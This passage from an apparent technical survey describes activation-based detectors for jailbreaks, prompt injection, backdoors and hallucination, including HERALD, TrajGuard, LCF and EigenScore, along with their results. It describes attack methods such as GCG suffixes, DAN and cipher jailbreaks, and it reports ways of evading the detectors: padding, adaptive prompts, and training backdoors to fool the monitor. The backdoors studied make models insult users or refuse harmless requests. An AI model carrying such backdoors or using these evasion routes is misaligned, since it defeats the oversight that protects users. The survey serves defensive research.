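c(h) = (h − h₀)·v / (v·v)

Here h₀ is the average harmless state, and v is the full difference from that state to the average harmful state. A value of 0 then means that a state is like the average harmless prompt along v, and 1 means that it is like the average harmful prompt.

The zero point of the projection depends on the reference point. The table shows this effect for three states from the toy example. The unit direction is (0.6, 0.8), and positive values indicate safe states.

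| Reference point | Its own projection | Safe state (4, 1) | Unclear state (0.5, 0.25) | Harmful state (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the origin) | 0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | −1.4 |
| Midpoint of the class means | 1.0 | 2.2 | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| Mean of a dataset that is 90% safe | 3.0 | 0.2 | −2.5 | −4.4 |
| Mean of the safe states | 3.5 | −0.3 | −3.0 | −4.9 |

Centring on the safe mean would give roughly half of the safe states in real data a negative sign. The safe mean is a useful reference for measuring how far an input departs from normal, but it is a poor boundary between safe and unsafe states. The midpoint between the two class means is a reasonable boundary if both classes have equal spread and both kinds of error are equally serious. The common mean changes so much with depth that each layer needs its own reference, and each token position may need one too.

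Centring subtracts the same number, c(h₀), from every projection, so it can change their signs but not their order. AUROC depends only on the order, so a high AUROC is not evidence that the zero point is correctly placed.

Cosine similarity behaves differently because centring also changes the length of each hidden state. The states (0.5, 0.25) and (5, 2.5) have the same raw cosine, but after centring on the midpoint their cosines are −0.89 and +0.89. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) predicted cosine similarities between words' hidden states from other measures, including the models' word associations. On average, the predictions explained 59% of the variation for centred states and 50% for raw ones.

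### One layer under different system prompts

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether projections at a single layer predict which jailbreaks succeed. They define an operational state as the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They kept each attack's text fixed and changed only the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Five system prompts described a personality, and the sixth condition was the default. None of the prompts mentioned safety.

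Describing a personality in the system prompt had a large effect on how often attacks succeeded. One attack, which appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, succeeded against Llama-2-13B-chat 14% of the time by default. The rate rose to 38% when the system prompt described someone open to new experiences and fell to 6% when it described someone agreeable. Against the smaller Llama-2-7B, a prompt describing a conscientious person raised the rate from 2% to 58%.

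For the probe, Park and colleagues combined 50 harmful requests with the six conditions, which gave 300 examples from Llama-2-13B-chat. Going by the reported rates, the attack succeeded in 56 of them. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from the hidden state at the last input token, before the model generated any output. The cross-validated AUROC was 0.971 at layer 4, 0.976 at layer 16 and 0.974 at layer 32. The average projection for each system prompt also had a correlation of 0.94 with its attack success rate, though this is based on only a few points.

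Part of this accuracy probably comes from features of the particular prompts. Each request appears six times, and the folds were stratified by outcome, so versions of the same request could fall into both training and test data. The probe also does as well at layer 4 as at layer 16, which is suspicious because the model has done little processing by layer 4. When Park and colleagues applied the probe to 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as "Philosophy Tutor", its AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation with attack success fell to 0.61. A probe trained on those role prompts reached 0.943 and 0.85. The direction carries over to new prompts with some loss, but the experiment did not test whether moving a hidden state along it would change the outcome.

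The results also complicate the choice of which mean to subtract when centring. If the system prompt shifts all hidden states along the direction, subtracting the default condition's mean puts zero in the wrong place for the other conditions. But subtracting each condition's own mean would erase the differences between conditions, which tracked the attack success rate.

A higher projection onto Park and colleagues' "refusal-related" direction meant that the jailbreak was more likely to succeed. Positive values therefore indicated danger, the reverse of the toy example, though a reader might easily assume from the name that they indicated refusal.

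### When the expected sign reverses

Even with a clear convention, a projection may not relate to behaviour in the expected way. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) compared two signals while models were answering jailbreak prompts. The first was the middle-layer projection onto a mean difference pointing from harmless to harmful prompts. The second was a margin, defined as the average next-token score of compliance words such as "Sure" minus that of refusal words such as "Sorry". A model leaning towards refusal should have a high projection and a low margin, so the two should be negatively correlated.

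The table gives the average correlation over the first five steps, with 60 harmful prompts per cell. The attacks were a conversation that builds up to the harmful request, an optimised suffix (GCG), and a nested fictional scenario (DeepInception).

| Model | Multi-turn conversation | GCG suffix | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.70 | −0.78 | −0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.30 |
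| Mistral-7B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | **+0.33** | −0.31 | **+0.17** |

Ten of the twelve correlations have the expected sign. Both exceptions are on Qwen, which has the expected sign under the GCG attack. Centring on a fixed reference could not correct the two unexpected signs, because subtracting a constant leaves a correlation unchanged.

The reversal on Qwen is in the relation between the projection and a fixed list of English words. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* attributes it to the word list, which may suit Qwen badly. The reversal does not show that harmful and harmless prompts swap sides, and the direction could still separate them. But even if a high projection goes with refusal on Llama, it may not on Qwen, and a relation checked under one attack may not hold under another.

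### Projections across layers

A model computes a hidden state at every layer, so each prompt yields a sequence of projections. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) proposes that the shape of this sequence distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. It predicts that the projection will start near zero and climb steadily through the layers for harmful prompts, but stay flat or fluctuate for harmless ones.

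For each layer, the HERALD detector uses linear discriminant analysis to estimate a direction, then computes the cosine similarity between that direction and the layer's hidden state at the last prompt token. A positive value indicates a harmful prompt. For a model with L layers, this produces a sequence p₁, p₂, …, p_L, which HERALD reduces to seven features. The table shows these features for two invented prompts in a five-layer model, with an onset threshold of 0.15. Prompt A has the sequence 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, and prompt B has 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.4.

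| Feature | Calculation | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value | p at the last layer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | average over all layers | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Rise | last value minus first value | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Curvature | average absolute value of (next − 2 × current + previous) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Monotonicity | share of steps between layers at which p increases | 1 | 0.5 |
| Onset layer | first layer at which p exceeds the threshold | 3 | 5 |
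| Value at onset | p at that layer | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A detector that used only the last layer would treat A and B alike. The other features show that A's projection rose smoothly from the start, while B's jumped at the end. In the real system, the onset threshold is the 90th percentile of projections in the training data, and a neural network with 288 parameters uses the seven features to make the final classification.

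Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on one dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, WildGuardMix, and tested it on eight benchmarks with four models. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. They average it over the harmful and safe classes, on a scale up to 100. These are the results for OLMo2-7B, the model on which HERALD did best, with the guard model Llama Guard 3 for comparison:

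| Detector | Average F1 | F1 on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Final value only | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| Best single layer | 88.5 | 96.5 |
| All layers, without the seven features | 88.4 | 97.1 |
| HERALD, all seven features | 89.3 | 98.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.8 | 96.4 |

Using the sequence scores 1.5 points higher than using the final value alone and 0.8 points higher than using the best single layer. The gain is about two points on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. Giving a small network the projections from all layers was no better on average than choosing one good layer, so the improvement depends on summarising the shape of the sequence well. The onset layer was the most useful addition.

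As a control, Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the harm directions with random ones, and the average F1 was still 79.9. Random directions can evidently partly separate the harmful and harmless prompts in these datasets, so much of HERALD's score does not depend on finding a direction for harm.

The measured sequences only partly support the proposed pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B, the projection increased at 83% of steps for jailbreaks and 49% for harmless prompts, as expected, but at only 58% for prompts expressing social stereotypes, which is close to the harmless rate. Mohammad and Bayazıt explain the pattern by saying that jailbreaks conceal their intent and the model detects it gradually. The onset layers fit this explanation less well. On average, jailbreaks crossed the threshold at layer 7 and direct harmful requests at layer 14, but if disguise delayed recognition, jailbreaks should cross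 later. The early layers may be responding to the distinctive style of jailbreak prompts.

Familiarity with that style may also inflate the WildJailbreak result, because the benchmark shares source material with the training set. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested this on 412 prompts that had little word overlap with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it. HERALD's F1 fell to 95.7 and Llama Guard 3's to 94.8, which reduced HERALD's lead from 2.0 points to 0.9.

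HERALD does worse where harm is implicit or depends on context. It trailed the best guard model by 4.3 points on ToxicChat and by 8.4 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. On Llama-3.1-8B, it also flagged 5.3% of ordinary requests from Alpaca. Padding also weakens the detector because it uses only the last token. Appending 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts lowered F1 on Llama-3.1-8B from 86.3 to 81.5. Using the highest projection over all layers instead kept F1 at 83.8 on the padded prompts but lowered it by 0.4 points on unpadded ones.

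The origin problem applies at every layer, because Mohammad and Bayazıt report no centring step and each p therefore contains a contribution from that layer's common mean. If this contribution grew with depth, every prompt's sequence would appear to rise. The 49% figure for harmless prompts suggests that this did not happen on Llama-3.1-8B, but it could on a model with a different common mean. Dividing by the length of the hidden state and using unit-length directions together raised F1 by 1.8 points over raw projections.

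### Projections across tokens

A sequence of projections across layers is complete before the model writes its first word, so it cannot capture anything that emerges only in the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, designed a detector for these later signals. They found that jailbreak prompts often produce hidden states close to those of harmless prompts, but that the states drift towards the region of openly malicious prompts as the model writes its answer.

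TrajGuard starts from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions. For each of eight selected layers, it compresses the hidden states to 64 numbers and records the mean and covariance of each group. While the model writes, the detector computes the distance from the current hidden state to each group. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to a deviation along directions in which the group itself varies widely. The score is

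r = (distance to the harmless group) − (distance to the malicious group)

and is positive when the state is closer to the malicious group.

This score is closely related to a centred signed projection. If both groups had the same covariance, the difference between the squared distances would be

2w·(h − m)

where w is the weight vector from linear discriminant analysis, with the malicious side positive, and m is the midpoint of the two means. That is a scaled projection with zero at the midpoint. TrajGuard uses a separate covariance for each group, which bends the boundary, but the two groups still fix where zero lies.

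Scores for single tokens are noisy, so TrajGuard processes them in several steps:

1. It averages each layer's scores over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then averages over the eight layers.
2. It updates a running score, which is 0.8 times the previous running score plus 0.2 times the new average.
3. It pauses generation if the running score stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row. The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of running scores on harmless validation data.
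4. It asks a language model, by default the one being monitored, whether the prompt and the partial answer are safe. If the verdict is "unsafe", generation stops. Otherwise the running score returns to zero and the model continues.

Suppose the average from step 1 jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. The running score becomes 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.74. With a threshold of 0.5, the score crosses at the fourth token and triggers the check at the sixth. If the average returned to 0 after one token, the running score would never exceed 0.20. The detector therefore responds to sustained drift but not to a brief spike. The rolling maximum that Guan and colleagues tested also detects a sustained stretch of high scores, but it keeps only the highest-scoring window.

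Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 kinds of jailbreak, using 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate, with GPT-4o judging which answers were harmful.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

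The comparison somewhat favours TrajGuard because the two guard models had only the prompt, while TrajGuard also had the answer. Its advantage was greatest for disguised requests. Llama Guard 3 blocked none of the successful attacks written in cipher, while TrajGuard cut the success rate of cipher attacks on Vicuna from 39% to 13%. The model has to decode such a prompt to answer it, and its hidden states then reflect the decoded request.

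TrajGuard's running geometric score produced too many false positives to be used alone. On Vicuna, TrajGuard without the language-model check added 18.4 percentage points of false positives on harmless prompts, compared with 1.0 for the full system. The score triggered the check 0.06 times per prompt on ordinary Alpaca requests, but 0.47 times on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It seems to react to sensitive topics as well as to harmful answers.

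The geometry's main benefit is speed. Liu and colleagues also tested a version without it that ran the language-model check every 40 tokens. False positives stayed at 1.0 points, but the added delay rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds per answer. They do not report attack success rates for this version, so it is unclear whether using the hidden states catches attacks that checking the text at regular intervals would miss.

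A token-by-token detector also takes time to catch an attack. TrajGuard intercepted most kinds of attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but DeepInception attacks took about 86, by which point much of a harmful answer may already be on the user's screen. Detection is faster when fewer high-scoring tokens are needed to trigger the check. Requiring only one token cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 5% to 2%, but raised the added false positives from 1.5 to 8.9 points. Requiring five lowered the added false positives to 0.8 points but let 10% of attacks through.

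Some of the remaining failures came from the language-model check. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on examples of cipher and DeepInception attacks. On Mistral, the success rate of DeepInception fell from 19% to 6%. The geometric part was unchanged, so it must already have flagged the additional answers that the new check stopped, and the original check had allowed them to continue.

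Liu and colleagues expect the two reference groups to need recalibrating for specialised fields such as medicine and law, where ordinary answers may lie far from the harmless reference instructions. They also warn that an attacker with full access to the model and the detector could search for prompts that keep the hidden states near the harmless group throughout the answer.

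## Variance and distance from normal activity

TrajGuard compares each hidden state with a harmless group and a malicious group, so it needs examples of both. A detector can also use only normal examples and flag whatever differs from them. This is useful because nobody can collect examples of future attacks, but the detector may also flag unusual inputs that are harmless.

Researchers use words like "variance", "spread" and "dispersion" for at least four different quantities:

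| Quantity | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Joint dispersion | The states of one prompt and its K reference prompts | mean of ‖hᵢ − m‖² over the K + 1 states, where m is their average |
| Answer spread (EigenScore) | The states of K answers sampled for one question | (1/K) log det(C + αI), where C records how similar the answers' states are |
| Layer spread | The scores z₁ to z_L of one input at L layers | mean of (z_ℓ − z̄)² over the layers, where z̄ is their average |
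| Mahalanobis distance | One state and a cloud of normal states | √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where μ and Σ are the cloud's mean and covariance |

These quantities can disagree. A model may give ten nearly identical answers to a question whose hidden state lies far from every normal example.

### Spread among a prompt and its reference states

NeuroArmor generates three safe variants of a prompt from fixed templates, then computes joint dispersion over all four prompts. Lin and colleagues give no formula for this dispersion, but the mean squared distance to the centroid (the average) is a natural choice.

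Suppose the three reference states are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). Their centroid is (2, 1) and their dispersion is 1.33. The table shows the effect of adding the prompt's state to them.

| Prompt state | Centroid of all four | Squared distances (references, then prompt) | Joint dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.9) | (2, 0.975) | 0.00, 2.05, 1.95, 0.01 | 1.00 |
| (−1, −0.5) | (1.25, 0.625) | 0.70, 1.95, 3.45, 6.33 | 3.11 |

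A prompt in the middle of its references lowers the dispersion, and a distant one raises it. In general, if the prompt lies at distance r from the references' centroid,

joint dispersion = K/(K + 1) × (dispersion of the references) + K/(K + 1)² × r²

For (−1, −0.5), r² is 11.25, so the two terms are 1.00 and 2.11, and only the second depends on the prompt. If the references were (2, 1), (−1, 4) and (5, −2), their centroid would still be (2, 1), but the prompt (2, 0.9) would have a joint dispersion of 9.00. That is nearly three times the total of 3.11 for (−1, −0.5), even though (2, 0.9) is almost at the centroid. Joint dispersion can therefore be high just because the references are spread out. Computing r separately shows whether the prompt itself is far from the centroid.

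The measure's scale also depends on the model. Lin and colleagues set their cut-off at the 95th percentile of reference data, which was 1.36 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B. Their outlier rules never rely on dispersion alone. For example, one rule for severe outliers requires a dispersion above 1.6 times the cut-off and a projection gap above 1.1 times its own cut-off.

It is unclear how much dispersion contributes to NeuroArmor's performance. When Lin and colleagues reduced the detector to projection alone, the attack success rate on Llama-3 rose from 1.6% to 6.0% and the benign block rate rose from 22% to 51%. But this change also removed the cosine gap, so dispersion may have little to do with the worse results.

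### Distance from a cloud of normal states

In the formula for Mahalanobis distance, the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which normal states vary widely.

The three reference states can serve as a small cloud of points. They all lie on one line, running from upper left to lower right, so, as in linear discriminant analysis, their covariance matrix needs a small constant added to its diagonal, here 0.1. The states (4, −1) and (4, 3) are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.4 and 8.9, because (4, −1) lies further along the line, while (4, 3) lies in a direction perpendicular to it.

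The size of the added constant matters a great deal. With 1 instead of 0.1, the distances become 1.9 and 2.8. When normal examples are far fewer than the entries of a hidden state, many directions show little or no variation in the sample, and the constant largely determines how much they count. Shrinkage is a more systematic version of the same remedy:

Σ′ = (1 − ρ)Σ + ρvI

Here v is the average variance of the entries, I is the identity matrix and ρ is between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates a suitable ρ from the data. Liu and colleagues also apply shrinkage in TrajGuard, even after compressing each state to 64 numbers.

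A single mean and covariance describe normal states poorly if the states form several clusters. Suppose normal states lie near −5 and 5 on some axis, perhaps because half the prompts are about cooking and half about programming. A state at 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though no normal state is near it. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this problem by measuring the distance to the closest normal states, which is 5 in this case. However, they have to store the normal states and search through them.

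Both approaches also work on models that accept images as well as text. A method called Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) first learns a projection that separates safe from unsafe inputs, then compares distances to the two groups, using either Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, use a simpler score, the share of malicious examples among the k nearest neighbours:

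p = (malicious examples among the k nearest) / k

SALLIE averages p over a range of layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold. On Phi-3.5-vision, it reached an F1 of 0.87 over text and images together. On images alone, a version with only its threshold tuned to the model reached an F1 of 0.99 with no false positives. Many of the attack images consisted of rendered text, while the harmless images came from visual question-answering tests, so part of that score may reflect the type of image. SALLIE had higher balanced accuracy than the nearest-neighbour version of RCS on all three models, but RCS had the higher F1 on Phi-3.5.

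The threshold did not transfer well between models. On Gemma-4-E2B, which Azov and colleagues had kept out of the design process, resetting only the threshold raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.79 for text and from 0.68 to 0.98 for images. Both SALLIE and RCS need labelled attacks, about 20,000 in SALLIE's case, so they measure resemblance to known attacks rather than distance from normal activity.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

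Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) needs only normal examples. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary inputs, and that an attack makes some of these changes unusual. LCF calibrates on 200 clean examples and scores each input before the model writes its first token:

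1. At the last token of the prompt, it subtracts each layer's hidden state from the next one: δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.
2. It scales each entry of δ_ℓ by that entry's mean μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ on the clean examples, then takes the length of the result: s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖.
3. It converts each s_ℓ to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the clean average for that layer.
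4. It computes the Mahalanobis distance D between the resulting profile of z-scores and the average clean profile, using a shrinkage covariance across layers.
5. It replaces the answer with a fixed safe message if D exceeds a threshold.

The scaling in step 2 gives the most weight to entries that vary least. Suppose two entries of δ_ℓ have clean means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An input with the values 3 and 0.5 then has scaled deviations of 1 and 5, so s_ℓ is 5.1. The second entry contributes most of the score, although it moved a quarter as far from its mean as the first.

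Step 4 accounts for the tendency of neighbouring layers to vary together. If the z-scores of two layers have a correlation of 0.9, a profile of (2, 2) gives D = 2.1, while (2, −2) gives D = 8.9. The calculation gives higher scores to profiles that break the usual correlation than to those that follow it, although Min and colleagues expect a deviation spread over several correlated layers to produce a high score.

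LCF sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores on the clean examples, to target a false-positive rate of 10%. Before scoring each example, it re-estimates the covariance without that example.

### Results on backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Min and colleagues trained 14 backdoors into each of four models, combining two behaviours (insulting the user and refusing harmless requests) with seven kinds of trigger. Without a defence, the triggers worked 98 to 100% of the time on average. With LCF, most of them failed:

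| Model | Attack success, as reported | Attack success, all 14 backdoors | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The two success rates differ because Min and colleagues left one backdoored Llama-3-8B and one backdoored Qwen2.5-14B out of their averages. In both, the trigger still worked about 77% of the time. Their training had gone wrong in the same way, so they sometimes insulted users without any trigger, and LCF could barely distinguish triggered from clean inputs. Ordinary testing would probably reveal this fault, which is a reasonable argument for excluding the two models. But LCF assumes no knowledge of whether the model is compromised, so the averages over all 14 backdoors are also relevant.

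LCF also did poorly on two Llama-3 backdoors that remained in the average, both of which cause unwanted refusals. It missed 12% and 30% of their triggers, while a version that used only the third-to-last layer missed 1% and 0.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the single-layer version missed 70% of the triggers for one backdoor, while the full version caught them all. The most informative layer varies by model and attack, so using every layer reduces the risk of relying on the wrong one.

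At these false-positive rates, LCF would withhold about one ordinary answer in seven. Min and colleagues attribute the excess over the 10% target to random variation from using only 200 examples. However, the average rate is above the target for all four models, which suggests a systematic bias as well. This may be partly because the means and standard deviations in step 2 still include the example being scored, which makes clean calibration examples look slightly more normal than new ones.

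The jailbreak tests used the original models, without backdoors. DAN prompts tell the model to act as an AI without restrictions, and GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that LCF flagged.

| Model | DAN | GCG | Mild role-play | Harmful request, no jailbreak | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 65.5% | 62% | 27% | 13% |
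| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 84.5% | 100% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 99% | 94% | 61% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 92% | 22% |

On the three smaller models, LCF detected the unusual wording of jailbreaks much better than it detected plain harmful requests. Its AUROC for plain harmful requests on Llama-3 was only 0.65. LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks, reached 0.99 on the same prompts, so the model's internal activity does distinguish them from ordinary requests. Jailbreaks had their largest effect in the first few layers, where unusual strings of tokens would be expected to show up, which also suggests that LCF was detecting their wording. Plain harmful requests had their largest effect in the middle layers.

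Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model is supposed to process, such as an email. Min and colleagues inserted either a harmless change of task or a piece of malicious code into emails and programming questions. LCF flagged every harmless change of task on all four models, with false-positive rates of 13 to 19%. It also flagged all the malicious code in emails, but in programming questions it flagged 43% on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

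Distance from normal activity can have little to do with danger. For example, code looks normal in a programming question even when it is harmful. On Llama-3, one programming question scored 4.2, below the threshold of 5.6. Adding an instruction to write the reply in a simple cipher raised the score to 16.5. Adding an instruction to insert a command that would give an outsider control of the computer lowered it to 3.7.

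An attacker who can train the model can also train it to evade the detector. Min and colleagues added a penalty on D when training three Llama-3 backdoors. A moderate penalty did not help them evade the detector. With the strongest penalty, a trigger phrase placed before the request evaded it 76.5% of the time, and the other two triggers did so 16.5% and 4% of the time.

### Displacement and dispersion

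Min and colleagues describe LCF as a test of displacement, which occurs when an input's profile of layer scores moves away from the average clean profile. They contrast displacement with dispersion, in which the profile becomes more uneven across layers but its average stays the same. For example, a four-layer profile of (2, 2, 2, 2) has an average of 2 and a layer spread of 0, while a profile of (2, −2, 2, −2) has an average of 0 and a layer spread of 4.

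They tested the contrast on hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported. They checked whether LCF's distance was greater for questions the model got wrong, using 817 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.57 on Llama-3-8B, 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B, all close to chance. No single layer had an AUROC above 0.62.

Min and colleagues conclude that hallucination shows up as dispersion instead. On Llama-3, the average spread across layers was 0.754 for wrong answers and 0.666 for right ones, a difference of 13% that is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on Qwen was smaller and not quite statistically significant, and there was none on Gemma. They also report that variance was 1.73 times as high for wrong answers on Llama-3, but this overstates the effect because it is an average over only the eight layers out of 32 where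 the difference was statistically significant.

The contrast is also less clean than it sounds, because the two quantities are linked:

mean of z_ℓ² = z̄² + layer spread

Both example profiles have a mean square of 4, so they are equally far from an average clean profile of zero when the layers are uncorrelated. When the layers are positively correlated, the uneven profile is further away. A substantial increase in layer spread would therefore raise LCF's distance too, and the near-chance results suggest that the increase is too small to be useful. Timing may also matter, because LCF scores only the prompt, while Min and colleagues expect signs of hallucination to appear as the model writes. They suggested a dispersion-based detector but did not build one.

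### Spread among sampled answers

Another way to look for hallucination is to ask the model the same question several times. If it knows the answer, the answers should agree. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure this agreement in hidden states with EigenScore, so that two differently worded answers with the same meaning can still count as similar. They sample ten answers and take the hidden state of each one's last token at the model's middle layer. These ten states form the columns of a matrix Z, which gives

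C = ZᵀJZ

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(C + αI) = (1/K)(log λ₁ + … + log λ_K)

J subtracts from each state the average of its own entries, so each entry of C is a dot product between two answers' adjusted states. The λs are the eigenvalues of C + αI, which measure how far the states extend along each of K perpendicular directions. The constant α, set to 0.001, keeps the logarithm finite when answers are identical.

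The calculation is easy to follow for two answers whose states have length 1:

| Cosine between the answers | Eigenvalues of C | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 2 and 0 | −3.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 and 0.01 | −1.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.00 |

The score rises as the answers diverge, and most of the rise comes from the first small disagreements. J does not subtract the average answer, so C is not the usual covariance between answers, despite its name. The score therefore also depends on the length of the state vectors. Doubling every vector would raise EigenScore by about 1.4 without changing how much the answers agree, so scores from different models or layers are not comparable.

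Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore outperformed a comparison of the answers' wording by up to 8.9 AUROC points on question answering. It did less well in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested it alongside other detectors on four newer models, with five sampled answers instead of ten and hidden states averaged over each answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer, and SAPLMA is a classifier trained on hidden states from labelled true and false answers.

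| Task | EigenScore | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.59–0.64 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Summarisation | 0.50–0.54 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.66–0.82 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Code | 0.54–0.77 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |

EigenScore requires sampling several answers, so it takes more computation than perplexity, which needs only one. In question answering, perplexity did better on every model. EigenScore was most useful in mathematics and, on some models, code. It is close to chance on summarization, perhaps because good summaries of the same article can differ, whereas a mathematics problem usually has one correct result. Its benefit for code is uncertain. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) found no consistent advantage for EigenScore over signals from a single pass when predicting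 which programming problems a model would solve.

The D-Score avoids repeated sampling by measuring spread among the tokens of a single text, which makes it different from all four quantities in the opening table. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, place the hidden states of a text's tokens side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much the states extend along successive perpendicular directions. The score counts the values that are not much smaller than the largest:

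D-Score = number of i for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

With singular values of 10, 6, 4 and 1, the ratios of the largest to each are 1, 1.7, 2.5 and 10. Three of these are below τ = 3, so the D-Score is 3. Raimondi and colleagues expect unsupported claims to raise the D-Score because the model may represent both the claim and conflicting information. Across three models, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 on a set of factual errors and 0.57 to 0.62 on summaries with unsupported statements. These figures use the best layer for each model, so a layer chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Raimondi and colleagues also do not subtract the average hidden state, so that average probably accounts for much of σ₁, and a change in it could alter the D-Score.

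These experiments test for false statements, not for harmful requests or answers. A model that can describe how to do something dangerous may do so consistently, which would give a low EigenScore. Hallucination detection has the same problem when a model repeats a false answer. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this overconfidence by clipping the top and bottom 0.2% of hidden-state values.

### Length and unfamiliar topics

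Text length can affect these measures directly. A text's D-Score cannot exceed its number of tokens, so a short false statement may score lower than a long accurate explanation. Raimondi and colleagues also warn that diverse or complex text can raise the score, and they recommend calibrating separately for different lengths.

Length does not explain LCF's results on prompt injection, although an injected prompt is always longer than the original. For each injected change of task, Min and colleagues compared the added length with the increase in score. The correlation was negative for every model and both kinds of material (−0.17 to −0.67), so longer additions tended to raise the score less.

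Topic is harder to rule out as the reason an input looks abnormal. LCF's calibration on general instructions did not work for emails or programming questions, and Min and colleagues had to recalibrate it on clean examples of each. Without that step, an ordinary email could look abnormal because the calibration set contained no emails. *Trust The Typical* (2026) detects harm as departure from a collection of safe prompts, and it includes off-topic queries in its definition of harmful inputs. That definition may suit a bank's customer-service assistant, which has no need to answer questions about chemistry. In a general-purpose assistant, it would flag unusual but legitimate questions.

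Recalibrating on recent user traffic would make more topics count as normal, but it would also make any attacks in that traffic count as normal. It is safer to collect harmless prompts on the same unfamiliar topics as the harmful ones, in similar styles and lengths, and check whether the detector still ranks the harmful prompts higher.

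## Consistency with safe versions of the same prompt

A detector can avoid mistaking an unfamiliar topic for danger by comparing each prompt with other versions of it. If the versions share a topic, the topic cannot explain differences between their hidden states. Researchers first used such comparisons to look for truth, pairing each statement with its negation. NeuroArmor compares each prompt with safe variants.

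### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) start from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" They turn each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the hidden state at the end of each. One text must be true and the other false, but the method has no information about which.

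The two hidden states also differ simply because the texts end in different words. CCS removes most of this difference by centring the two groups separately. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A linear probe then converts each centred state into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

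loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence and is small only if at least one probability is close to zero. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 every time.

| p⁺ ("Yes" text) | p⁻ ("No" text) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
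|---|---|---|---|---|
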